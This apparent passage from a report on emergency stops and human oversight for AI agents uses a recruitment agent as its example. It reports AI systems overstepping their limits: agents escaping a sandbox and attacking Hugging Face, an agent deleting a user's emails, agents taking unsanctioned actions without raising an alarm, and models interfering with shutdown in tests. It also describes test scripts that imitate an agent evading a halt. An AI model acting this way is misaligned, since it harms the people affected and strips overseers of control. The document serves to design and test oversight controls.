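4. Save the logs and the list of unfinished tasks, then shut down both agents and their automatic restart.
5. Find the scheduled jobs, and cancel each one or give it to a person.
6. Ask every connected service which instructions it has accepted but not yet carried out, and cancel them where possible.

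Software can carry out the first four steps within seconds, but the last two need some judgment. For example, cancelling the evening reminders could cause candidates to miss interviews that recruiters still want to hold, so someone may have to send those reminders by hand. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can make a problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

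If the agent uses a recruiter's own account, revoking its credentials locks her out as well, perhaps just when she needs to write to applicants. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises giving each agent workload its own identity, with access that the organisation can revoke. Some services also continue to accept a digital key until it expires, even after someone has withdrawn the permission behind it. With a key that lasted an hour, the agent could still finish the day's batch of 1,200 rejections, whereas a five-minute key would let it send at most 100 more.

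Short-lived credentials also help when nobody triggers a stop. In many process plants, losing power or a control signal automatically moves the process towards a safe condition. Similarly, if an agent's access expires unless a separate system renews it, a failure of that system stops the agent. This protection disappears if the agent's own program can renew the access.

### The NCSC's advice on pulling the plug

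The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had acted without authorisation. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

The NCSC advises organisations always to run agents in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that controls what they can communicate with. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that organisations should also always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately once someone detects or reports an incident. Ending the agent's own processes may not be enough. In Gulf News's paraphrase, emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and interrupt the links between agents and the infrastructure running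 their models. Together, these controls cover at least three of Perez's sites and match the combination that suits the recruitment agent.

An organisation can only cut the connections it knows about. According to DIGIT, the NCSC also recommends documenting which activities are inside and outside the agent's scope, and considering the networks and services the agent can reach "directly or indirectly". The recruitment agent's indirect connections include whatever the diploma agent can reach. The provider should update the list of connections whenever it adds a tool, because otherwise the stop will not cut the new connection.

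The advice has no legal force, and its emphasis on an immediate halt is hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the AI Act. Article 14 requires that the system halt in a safe state, and an agent that stops instantly may be partway through a task.

### A safe state for a half-finished batch

Machinery engineers have long had to deal with this problem. The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop:

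- Category 0 removes the machine's power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and then removes the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and leaves the power on.

The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. For a software agent, the nearest equivalent of power is access, meaning the credentials and connections it uses to affect anything else. Blocking the gateway and the mail queue would stop the rejections, but cutting the electricity to the agent's server would leave the queue running.

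Suppose a recruiter halts the agent half an hour into the day's batch, when it has sent 600 rejections and 600 remain. It has just marked one of the remaining applicants as rejected in the employer's database but has not yet emailed her.

A category 0 stop would revoke all of the program's access at once. No more rejections would go out, but the program could not correct the half-processed applicant's record. With a good log, this is a small problem. If an agent controlled a chemical process, a category 0 stop could be the most dangerous option, because an abrupt halt can release heat or pressure.

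A category 2 stop would pause the agent but leave its access intact. This is convenient if the recruiter only wants to check a vacancy's criteria, because the agent can resume where it left off. It is unsuitable for an emergency, because a malfunctioning agent would still have the access it needs to continue. Some models have interfered with shutdown in controlled tests, so the stop must not depend on the agent's cooperation.

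Category 1 suits the half-finished batch best. The gateway and the mail server immediately stop all sending. Conventional software with its own access to the database then returns the half-processed applicant to the queue, saves a list of the 600 unsent rejections, and revokes the agent's credentials. Undoing the unfinished rejection is better than completing it, because the recruiter had some reason to distrust the agent's decisions and nobody can recall a sent email. The clean-up involves a single record, so 30 seconds is a generous limit. If the clean-up takes longer, the system should fall back to category 0. If the agent is trying to reach systems outside its task, the system should use category 0 from the start, because cutting the agent off then matters much more than one misfiled applicant.

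This arrangement satisfies both the NCSC's advice and the Act, because the harmful activity ends immediately and only the cleanup takes longer. The halted state must also stay safe, so a recruiter must take over any vacancy that closes before the agent is back in service.

### Two emergency stops in 2026

In two incidents, the person who needed to stop an agent had no proper means of doing so. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, with reduced safeguards, could carry out cyberattacks. Perez recounts that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which noticed the attack and ended it before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI took days to trace the intrusion to its own agents. It says the incident did not affect customer data or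 the operation of its products.

Hugging Face could block the intruding agents from its own systems, but it could not switch them off because they belonged to another company. Any other target had to protect itself. Hugging Face also could not ask the operator to halt the agents, because it did not know who the operator was. The NCSC addressed this problem in August by advising organisations to make it as easy as possible for outsiders to identify their agents' activity. For the recruitment agent, every message should carry the employer's name and a contact who can order a halt, because an applicant who receives three contradictory decisions in a minute may notice the fault before the employer does.

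Perez acknowledges that the incident also revealed a site missing from his six, the channel through which the agents communicated. If an operator halts agents one at a time, those still running may take over the work. The stop for the recruitment agent has to shut down both that agent and the diploma agent, and close the connection between them.

Summer Yue, the Meta director whose OpenClaw agent began deleting her email in February 2026, knew which agent was at fault but could not halt it from where she was. Reports differ on the damage. TechBriefly (2026) puts it at more than 200 emails and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* at hundreds, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them. All three rely mainly on Yue's own account.

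Her typed commands, like her original instruction, were only text in the model's input and reached none of the six sites. She halted the agent at its server by killing the processes on her computer. Withdrawing the agent's access to the mailbox might also have worked. Many email services allow this from any web browser, but she would have had to find the setting while the agent was deleting messages, and it is unclear whether her setup had one.

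A stop control therefore has to bypass the conversation with the agent. A button that only sends the agent the word "stop" would have the same weakness as Yue's messages. The control also has to work from wherever the overseer is likely to be, so a recruiter who supervises the agent from home must be able to halt it from there.

### How people have stopped AI systems

Two incidents cannot show how often people manage to stop a harmful system. The widest evidence comes from Perez's study of the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database. He used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400. They first coded whether AI was central to the harm. After Perez resolved their disagreements, 1,213 incidents remained. For each of these, the models recorded what, if anything, had stopped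 the system and whether a stop would have been feasible.

Nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. The study did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. For example, it recorded no stop when a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall and resumed its patrol, even though the mall took its robots out of service within days.

The other 241 incidents ended as follows:

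| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

Built-in stops account for only 13% of the total. Most of the others required an institution to make a decision, which can take days or months. An agent that sends its whole batch in an hour will usually have finished by then.

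Perez also examined why nobody had stopped the 972 systems. In 340 cases, a stop was available but unused. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but missing, because 506 lacked the legal authority and 126 lacked the technical capacity. The pattern was reversed among agentic systems, where 30 of 35 cases lacked the technical capacity. Only six of those 30 were software agents.

Perez's study includes 120 incidents with agentic systems. People or machines stopped 38 of them, and the other 82 ran their course. A stop was missing in 35 of those 82, and in the remaining 47 one was available but nobody used it. Perez does not make the comparison, but his totals show that even with agentic systems, an unused stop was more common than a missing one, so building the mechanism would have helped in fewer than half of the 82 incidents.

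The coding limits how reliable these figures are. The two models agreed on whether AI was central in 91% of incidents, on what had stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but 60% is still weak agreement for a question on which several findings depend. There is no agreement figure for the choice between legal and technical gaps.

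Perez resolved disagreements between the models with rules he had set beforehand, and decided disputed cases about agents or physical harm himself. He also checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding in five. Under one of his rules, he coded deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, which partly explains why the share of legal gaps is large. The comparison between agents and other systems was exploratory and not one of his registered hypotheses.

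Finally, the database contains only reported incidents, mostly ones in which something went wrong. A recruiter who halts an agent after three bad emails will probably never appear in it. The study therefore suggests that built-in stops have played a small part in ending publicly reported harm, but its 80% figure does not show that stops fail 80% of the time.

### Who may stop the agent

The 47 unused stops make it important to decide in advance who should act. The NCSC addressed this in guidance published before its August advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, organisations should decide before deployment who owns the agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it.

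IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should stop AI that is embedded in business software. Both must be able to stop the recruitment agent, because each controls part of it. But the recruiter on duty is likely to see the problem first, so she needs one control that starts the whole stop sequence, including the parts that run on the provider's systems. Harshil Parikh of the software-security company Checkmarx, quoted by Professional Security, says that someone must be able to stop an agent immediately, "without a meeting".

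How many people should be able to stop an agent depends on how much harm a mistaken stop could do. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled her. California's rules for oil refineries let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

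That division makes sense where stopping is itself dangerous. An unnecessary halt of the recruitment agent would delay some rejections by a few hours, so every recruiter who oversees it should be able to halt it alone. An employer that requires a manager's signature is guarding against needless halts, which do less harm than late ones. The company that supplies the language model has more reason to require a second opinion, because halting the model would interrupt many other businesses.

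The system also has to check who is giving the command. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger posing as its owner. A competitor or a prankster could use an unprotected stop to disrupt an employer's hiring. The check must not take long, so recruiters can sign in at the start of a shift and then halt the agent with one action.

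Requiring a login would be wrong for some physical systems. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. A plain switch on the oven would be better. For the recruitment agent, the comparable danger is that nobody with access is on duty. The employer can avoid this by letting the agent send rejections only during staffed hours.

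### What evidence is enough

If a recruiter has to prove that the agent is malfunctioning before she halts it, she will usually be too late. The employer should write down signs that justify an immediate halt, such as the agent rejecting everyone who applied for a job or writing to someone who never applied. Software can continuously watch for unusual behaviour at a gateway. Sherlock's examples include sudden spikes in the rate of calls, large or strange data transfers and repeated refusals of permission.

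An incident at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows why this evidence should come from outside the agent. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The team later found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. The agents had not raised the alarm. If the recruitment agent wrote its own activity report, a fault that caused wrong rejections might also make the report misleading, so recruiters should rely on records from the gateway and the mail server instead.

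Some failures develop over several steps, none of which is alarming on its own. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of an agent's violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. If an agent works in seconds, a person could not read the alert in time, so the warning is useful only if software can pause the agent automatically.

A rule also has to specify what happens while people are still investigating. According to Gulf News, OpenAI says it should pause the activity behind its most severe monitoring alerts unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The strength of this rule is that the activity stops even if responders are unsure or don't respond. But 30 minutes is too long for the recruitment agent, which could send 600 rejections in that time. Its software should pause sending as soon as a serious alert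 appears and let a recruiter release it if the alert is false. Pausing does little harm, and the minutes before the pause usually make up most of the delay in stopping an agent.

Even a quick response needs preparation. In an August statement, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, called for real-time oversight and clear response plans, and said that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough.

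### Who restarts it

Restarting an agent should require more approval than stopping it, because a premature restart can repeat the original harm, while an unnecessary stop wastes a few hours. One recruiter can halt the recruitment agent alone, but restarting it should require approval from both the provider's engineers, who can say whether they have found the cause, and a hiring manager, who knows what has happened to the applicants. Gulf News similarly distinguishes technical teams, who understand how to disconnect a system, from business teams, who understand what an interruption could affect.

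Before they agree to a restart, they should confirm that:

- the provider has identified the cause and either removed it or blocked the affected function;
- no task from before the halt is still running in another service;
- the agent has new credentials, limited to what it needs;
- the employer knows which applicants the fault affected and has begun to correct the results.

If an update caused the fault, returning to the previous version may be the quickest remedy. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook that Perez examines, requires developers to document a rollback plan and how long a rollback takes to reach every endpoint. The recruitment provider should give employers the same information, because the faulty version would keep deciding some applications until the rollback reached every server.

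The employer should not release the 600 rejections that were waiting when the agent stopped, because the faulty version produced them. The agent has to evaluate those applicants again, and it should not automatically reload its old working memory, which might contain the mistaken instruction that caused the problem.

A staged return is safer than turning everything back on at once. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 and later restored access in stages. The last stage came after it had trained a filter to block the bypass the government had cited. The recruitment agent could restart with a single vacancy, a low sending rate and a recruiter's approval for each rejection. The employer can expand its use once recruiters have seen enough correct decisions.

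### What to do about completed effects

Stopping the agent does not withdraw the rejections sent to the 600 applicants in the first half hour. The employer first needs to identify these applicants, using the mail server's log because the agent's record may be incomplete.

The employer's next step depends on the fault. If the agent rejected everyone who applied for one job, the employer can reinstate them all and write to them the same day. If the recruiter stopped the agent for an unrelated reason and its ordinary error rate applies, about 12 of the 600 rejections are wrong and nobody knows which. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would take 20 hours. Telling all 600 people that their applications were under review would be faster, but it would raise false hopes for about 588 of them. The employer would do better to review the rejections first, starting with the vacancies that close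 soonest.

Besides sending emails, the agent may have changed database records or booked interviews, and the diploma agent may have sent applicants' personal details to universities. Someone needs to be responsible for correcting each effect, or for telling the people concerned if it can't be corrected. This can be a large task. According to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

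The employer should keep the affected vacancies open until the reviews are complete. If someone else has already accepted the job, reinstating an applicant would correct the database but give her no chance of being hired.

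## Testing whether the stop works

The recruitment agent's stop depends on software at two companies, a mail server, several credentials and a recruiter who knows which control to use. Each of these can work in a demonstration and still fail on a busy morning. A provider that wants to rely on the stop under Article 14 therefore has to halt the agent many times, in the conditions where people would need to, and record what happens.

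### The claim and the conditions

A test needs a claim that could turn out to be false. "The agent has a stop button" is true of any agent with a button on its screen. For the recruitment agent, the provider and the employer could claim that any recruiter on duty can halt it with one action, and that after this action:

- sending ends within 60 seconds, and at most 20 more messages go out;
- within the same minute, neither the agent nor the diploma agent is running or able to restart;
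- within the same minute, every applicant whose rejection was unfinished is back in the queue;
- within an hour, a person has cancelled or taken over every job the agent had scheduled.

A trial that misses any of these limits counts as a failure, even if the agent eventually halts.

The trials should cover at least four conditions. The simplest is normal load, with the agent sending 20 messages a minute and everything else working. Another is peak load. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires algorithmic trading firms to test their systems and controls every year at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. By that standard, if the recruitment agent has never exceeded 20 messages a minute, the test should run it at 40.

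Testing a stop in mid-task requires precise timing, because the risky moment falls between the agent marking an applicant as rejected and emailing her. If that gap lasts a tenth of a second in each three-second cycle, only one random press in 30 falls within it, and 59 random presses would hit it about twice. The test software should therefore trigger the stop during that gap.

In the trials with a failed component, testers disable one part at a time, such as the service that checks recruiters' logins or the connection to the provider's server. The agent can also be the faulty part. Perez warns that a capable system may evade an attempt to halt it, so some trials should use a script that imitates such an agent by ignoring the halt, retrying through the recruitment website and starting a copy of itself.

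Most of this testing should be done on a copy of the system, with invented applicants and a mail server that delivers nothing. But the copy may lack a connection that the live system has, so a few trials should halt the live agent too. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, examined ten trading firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). It reports that some firms take a similar approach to new algorithms, sending small pilot trades to the real market and watching them closely.

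A live test can cause harm if its test data stays in use afterwards. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, describes a weekend recovery test at the broker Knight Capital in October 2011. One trading desk went on using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Whoever runs a live test should finish by removing the invented applicants and checking that they are gone.

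### What to measure

Testers should measure the time to halt using end times from the mail server and the recruitment website, not the agent's own log. They should separately count the actions completed after the command. An agent that sends 40 messages a minute and takes 45 seconds to stop meets the 60-second limit but sends 30 messages after the command, ten more than the claim allows.

After halting the agent, testers have to check every connected system for live processes, queued messages and scheduled jobs. They should also try the agent's old credentials, since some services accept them for a while after revocation. The search must last long enough to catch delayed effects. If testers halt the agent at ten in the morning and go home at five, they will miss the interview reminders that the calendar service sends in the evening. They can move the clock forward in the copy of the system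 instead of waiting.

The safe state is the easiest of the four measures to check automatically. Software compares the employer's database with the mail server's log and records a failure if the agent marked even one applicant as rejected without telling them, or sent a rejection without marking it in the database.

### Unannounced drills

Software-triggered trials don't test the recruiter's response. To test it, a coordinator makes the agent appear to reject every applicant for an invented job and records when the recruiter presses the stop. Only the coordinator and one manager should know about the drill, because a recruiter who expected it would have the control open and be waiting for the signal. The coordinator also needs a way to call off the drill if something really goes wrong.

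Drills should involve whoever is on duty, including the newest recruiter and the one working from home. The coordinator should record how long the recruiter takes to react separately from how long the software takes to halt, because more training will not fix a delay caused by a slow mail server. Noticing a wrong rejection among many correct ones is a different skill from stopping the software and needs its own test.

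Some stops also depend on reaching another person. The European Commission's regulation requires trading firms to test their emergency contact procedures periodically, including those for outside trading hours. The employer can test the provider's emergency number by calling it outside business hours.

### How many trials support a claim

If a stop fails in a fraction *p* of attempts and the trials are independent, it works in all *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A stop that fails 5% of the time would therefore pass 59 trials in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, and a worse stop would be less likely to pass. After 59 trials without a failure, testers can reject a failure rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence.

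To find the number of trials for any other claim, choose a confidence level *C* and require that (1 − *p*)ⁿ be no greater than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence and a failure rate of 5%, the result is 58.4, which rounds up to 59. For a failure rate of 1%, it is 298.1, which rounds up to 299.

| Trials, all successful | Failure rate rejected at 95% confidence |
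|---|---|
| 1 | 95% or more |
| 10 | 26% or more |
| 59 | 5% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |

A stop that fails nine times out of ten can still pass a single demonstration. A 95% confidence level means that the test method would wrongly approve a stop with a 5% failure rate at most 5% of the time, not that the stop has a 95% chance of working.

One failure in 93 trials also supports a failure rate below 5%, provided the testers chose the number 93 beforehand. They may not keep adding trials until the figures look acceptable. If engineers repair the fault, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different stop.

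The formula assumes that the trials are independent and represent real emergencies. Fifty-nine presses by one engineer on an idle agent in one afternoon meet neither condition. If the login works at two o'clock, it will almost certainly work at five past, so the later presses add little information. Suppose a fifth of real emergencies occur at peak load, when the stop always fails. All 59 presses on the idle agent would still succeed, despite a true failure rate of 20%. If the testers had drawn their conditions at random from the agent's actual working pattern, the chance of 59 successes would have been about two in a million.

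Testers who want to make the same claim for each of the four conditions need 59 trials in each, or 236 in total. At five minutes per trial, software can run them in about 20 hours, spread over different days, times and configurations. An employer can therefore make a strong claim about the software, but only a modest one about its staff, because unannounced drills are much less frequent. A year of monthly drills without a failure only rules out a failure rate of 22% or more, and with one drill a year it would take 59 years to rule out a rate of 5% or more.

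### Stops that depend on several sites

To halt the recruitment agent completely, the gateway must block its calls, the mail server must freeze its queue, the server running it must shut it down, and the server running the diploma agent must shut that agent down too. If each of these four sites halts 99% of the time and they fail independently, all four halt in about 96% of attempts (0.99⁴), so the stop as a whole fails about once in 25 attempts.

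But one command has to reach all four sites, so a single fault may affect them all. For example, each site may need the same login service to confirm that the recruiter is allowed to stop the agent. The table compares three cases.

| Cause of failure | All four sites halt | No site halts |
|---|---|---|
| Each site fails independently 1% of the time | 96.1% | 1 in 100 million |
| The login service fails 1% of the time and causes every failure | 99% | 1 in 100 |
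| Each site fails independently 1% of the time, and the login service fails a further 2% | 94.1% | 1 in 50 |

The second row shows that a shared fault can make the overall success rate look better, because the sites fail on the same attempts. But each failure is much more serious, because a failed login service leaves everything running, while a failure at one site still leaves the other three limiting what the agent can do. In the third row, engineers test each site by sending it a direct command, so they measure 99% four times and never discover the login problem.

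Shared faults also weaken backups. Blocking the gateway would stop new rejections, and so would revoking the agent's access to the mail account. If each measure fails independently 1% of the time, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If both need a login service that fails 2% of the time, they fail together at least 200 times as often. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop at each site where someone can halt an agent. Each site would be useful as a backup only if it had its own route for the stop command, and a test with the login service switched off would show whether it did.

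Testing the whole stop sequence is better than testing its parts. A run of 299 successful complete halts supports a failure rate below 1%, whether or not the sites share a fault, as long as the trials reproduce the conditions in which the fault appears. Testing the four sites separately would take 299 trials at each, or 1,196 in total, and would support the same claim only if the sites failed independently.

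### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight lost far more the following summer than it had from the leftover test data. On 1 August 2012, the broker began using new code in the router that sent its orders to the market. According to the SEC, a technician had copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. A new type of order activated an old function on the eighth server. Knight had not used that function since 2003, and it no longer registered when an order had been filled. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

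If those trades came at a steady pace, a halt after five minutes would have prevented about eight ninths of them. But Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began making the same error. A drill should therefore check that people halt the agent before they try to fix it.

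Knight also did not act on 97 emails that an internal system sent before the market opened. The emails mentioned the router and named the old function, but staff did not generally read messages of that type. The firm's main monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts about the firm's financial exposure. It also lagged when volumes were high, so its reports were inaccurate that morning. Testing the tool at peak load could have exposed the lag.

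Knight had reviewed its controls the year before, mostly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked as intended. The review did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Tests based on a list of existing controls cannot reveal that a control is missing. Testers should also start from an agent's possible failures, such as a sudden wave of identical rejections, and work out what would stop each one.

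### Stop requirements for trading and machinery

Since January 2018, EU law has required every firm engaged in algorithmic trading to have what the European Commission calls "kill functionality". The firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client are responsible for each order. Shutting down an algorithm must not create disorderly trading conditions, which is similar to the safe state requirement in Article 14.

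A firm must show every year that these controls work. Its annual stress test covers the kill functionality, and it must also review and test its business-continuity arrangements, which include the policy for using that functionality. The firm's risk managers use the results to write a self-assessment, which its internal auditors check and its senior managers approve. The firm must fix any deficiency they find. Some limits are automatic. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable itself until a designated person turns it back on.

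These rules for trading algorithms do not come from the AI Act. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, notes that AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use under the Act. Trading algorithms therefore face more specific rules on testing their stop mechanisms than recruitment agents, which the Act does treat as high-risk.

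The machinery standard ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015) requires that a single human action trigger an emergency stop. The stop function must be available and operational at all times, and must override all other functions without impairing other protective measures. The standard doesn't apply to machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

Much of this applies to the recruitment agent. The requirement that a stop work "at all times" suggests testing it when a recruiter's session has expired or the agent is in the middle of an update. A stop that overrides other functions must also override automatic retries and restarts. If it also switched off the log of which applicants received a rejection, it would impair another protective measure. The exception in ISO 13850 implies that a successful stop test is no evidence about the wrong rejections the agent makes in ordinary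 operation. The employer can also borrow from trading the ability to cancel one group of actions or all of them, the tests at twice the peak volume, and a record linking every message to the agent that sent it.

Other features of trading and machinery stops do not carry over to agents. A trading firm's orders go to known venues that accept cancellations, whereas an agent may use tools that have no cancel function. Trading rules also leave executed orders alone because the firm can usually reverse them with new trades, at a price, but an employer cannot undo the rejection of a job applicant that way. People near a machine can usually see whether it has stopped, while an agent that looks idle may have left work running elsewhere. And a press or saw does not work around a power cutoff, so machinery testing has no equivalent to the trials with a script that evades the halt.

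The trading rules set neither a number of trials nor a maximum failure rate for the kill functionality. ISO 13850 requires the controls that perform an emergency stop to reach a minimum reliability level, which related standards define by a maximum probability of dangerous failure per hour. The trials described above estimate the share of stop commands that fail, which is not directly comparable with a rate per hour, so the provider of an agent still has to choose its own limit.

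### Published methods for the AI Act

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into verification methods. It distinguishes controls, which are process-based checks of areas such as documentation and governance, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. One method checks a manual override by confirming that a human operator can take control "at any time during operation". A related method assesses whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary.

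They classify both as controls, along with the rest of their seven methods for human oversight, so an assessor could complete that part of the list without ever halting the system. Their tests appear mainly under other headings. Those for robustness include stress testing with extreme loads and chaos engineering, which means deliberately causing faults in a realistic environment to see whether the system copes. They regard controls and tests as complementary, and the obvious way to combine them here is to apply the stress and the faults to the override itself. Even then, no finite set of trials can confirm that an operator can take control at *any* time, so a report should give the failure rate that the trials rule out.

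*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a similar choice, with checklists at one extreme and experiments with the people who oversee the system at the other. A checklist with items such as "There is a stop button" takes little effort, but it may certify oversight that does not work. Experiments provide real evidence of whether oversight works, but they require time and expertise in psychology. The paper suggests combining the two, for example by running experiments where a checklist gives no clear answer.

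The objection that testing costs too much is much weaker for a stop mechanism than for human judgment. Software can run hundreds of halts overnight, and testers can define success without a theory of automation bias. A provider that submits only a checklist for its stop mechanism can therefore hardly argue that testing was too expensive.

### Who should do the testing

The provider and the employer each have to run part of the tests, because only the provider can build a copy of the system and disable its components, and only the employer can organise drills for its recruiters or halt its own mail account. Their contract should give each the right to test the other's part. The stop should also work when the provider's staff are unavailable. ESMA expects trading firms that use outside suppliers to be able to suspend trading unconditionally, without the supplier's consent or intervention. An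 employer can test whether it can stop its own system independently by running a drill in which nobody at the provider may help.

The engineers who built the stop should not be the only people to judge it, since they tend to test the failures they thought of when they designed it. Trading firms assign the assessment to risk managers and the audit to someone else, but the FCA found that some firms' self-assessments still left out parts of the rules. Firms that used third-party algorithms relied on the vendors' simulation tests, and some had a poor understanding of how the vendors had developed the algorithms. When firms brought in external auditors, the audits often led to recommendations and follow-up actions.

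A small employer will probably not hire an auditor for one agent, but it can ask the provider for the raw results and repeat a few trials itself. A provider that sells to hundreds of employers has more reason to commission outside testers, as California's advisers propose for the largest models. After its trading failure, Knight reached a settlement with the SEC that required it to pay for an independent consultant to review its controls, as well as a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

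### When a change voids earlier results

Part of Knight's problem dated from 2005, when the company moved the function that counted filled orders to another part of the router's code and did not retest the old trading function that depended on it. The error remained harmless for seven years because nothing activated the old trading function. The SEC concluded that a written protocol requiring a retest could have revealed the error.

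ESMA lists changes after which a trading firm should consider retesting, including new decision rules, new markets, changes to the kill switch's logic, a different data supplier and retraining a machine-learning component. The table adapts the idea to the recruitment agent.

| Change | Why earlier results may not hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the language model | The agent may react differently to a blocked call or start more helper agents | Full halts in all four conditions |
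| New tool or channel | The stop may not reach it | Trials in which the agent is using the new tool |
| New permission or credential | Revoking the old access may leave the new access valid | Attempts to use every credential after a halt |
| Higher sending limit | More messages go out in the same time | Peak-load trials |
| Change to the stop itself | Any site may behave differently | Everything |
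| New recruiters or shifts | They may lack access or practice | Unannounced drills |

When the model changes, results for a stop that relies on the agent to shut itself down are void and the full set of trials must be repeated, but trials of a gateway that blocks every call regardless of what the model does remain informative. Language models change often, which is another reason to build the stop outside the agent. The provider should also insist on a fixed version of the model, because it can't retest after an update it doesn't know about.

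ESMA warns that a series of minor adjustments may together alter a system's behaviour without ever prompting a test. A provider can guard against this by repeating the full set of tests at fixed intervals, regardless of what has changed, and by comparing the live system with the version it last tested. Some firms in the FCA's review also look for changes that staff should have classified as material but did not. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* leaves open how often to retest oversight after updates or changes of staff, and the Act does not specify an interval for retesting a stop.

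### What the test report must contain

A reader who was not present should be able to tell from the report what the testers did and how far the result extends. For the recruitment agent, it should contain:

- the claim, its limits, and the number of trials the testers had planned;
- the versions of the model and software, with the tools, permissions and sending limits in force;
- the number of trials in each condition, including failed and abandoned ones;
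- the longest time to halt and the largest number of messages sent after a command, as well as the averages;
- everything that was still running after each halt, and every applicant left in an inconsistent state;
- the results of the unannounced drills, separate from those of the software trials;
- who ran the tests, and whether they had helped to build the stop;
- the faults found, their repair and the results of the retest;
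- the conditions nobody tested, and the changes that would void the results.

A useful entry would read: "At 40 messages a minute, 59 of 59 halts met all limits. The slowest took 24 seconds, and the agent sent 16 messages in that time. This supports a failure rate below 5% at peak load for this version." "Stop function tested successfully" is less useful because it could describe a single test on an idle system.

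The overall layout could follow the trading regime's. A self-assessment template from the AFM, the Dutch financial regulator, has a separate entry for each article of the regulation, including the one on kill functionality, so omissions are easy to spot. ESMA expects the firm to state whether it complies with each relevant article and to clearly explain the reasons for its overall conclusion.

Finally, a named manager should sign a statement that the stop met its limits in the trials described. In March 2012, five months before the disaster, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" in place to comply with the market access rule. The wording was a drafting mistake, and he believed he was certifying that the controls themselves complied. The SEC held that the two statements were not equivalent and treated the defective certificate as a separate violation.

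## Testing whether human approval works

A test of the stop has a clear result, because the agent either halts within its limits or does not. An approval gate is harder to test, because the test must also cover the reviewer's judgement. The software may hold every rejection until a recruiter accepts it, as designed, and she may still accept all 24 of the day's mistaken ones.

### What a reviewer needs

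*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to identify four conditions, all of which a reviewer must meet to reduce the risks of an AI system.

| Condition | What it means for a recruiter | How she could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She has the authority to refuse a rejection, and her refusal takes effect | Managers routinely overrule her |
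| Epistemic access | She understands the agent's weak points, has the applicant's file and has time to read it | The screen shows only a name and a rank |
| Self-control | She can keep her attention on the task and act on her decision | She is exhausted after 180 cases |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to prevent wrong rejections | Her bonus depends on how many cases she clears |

A recruiter whom managers routinely overrule has what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", because her choice makes no difference to the applicant.

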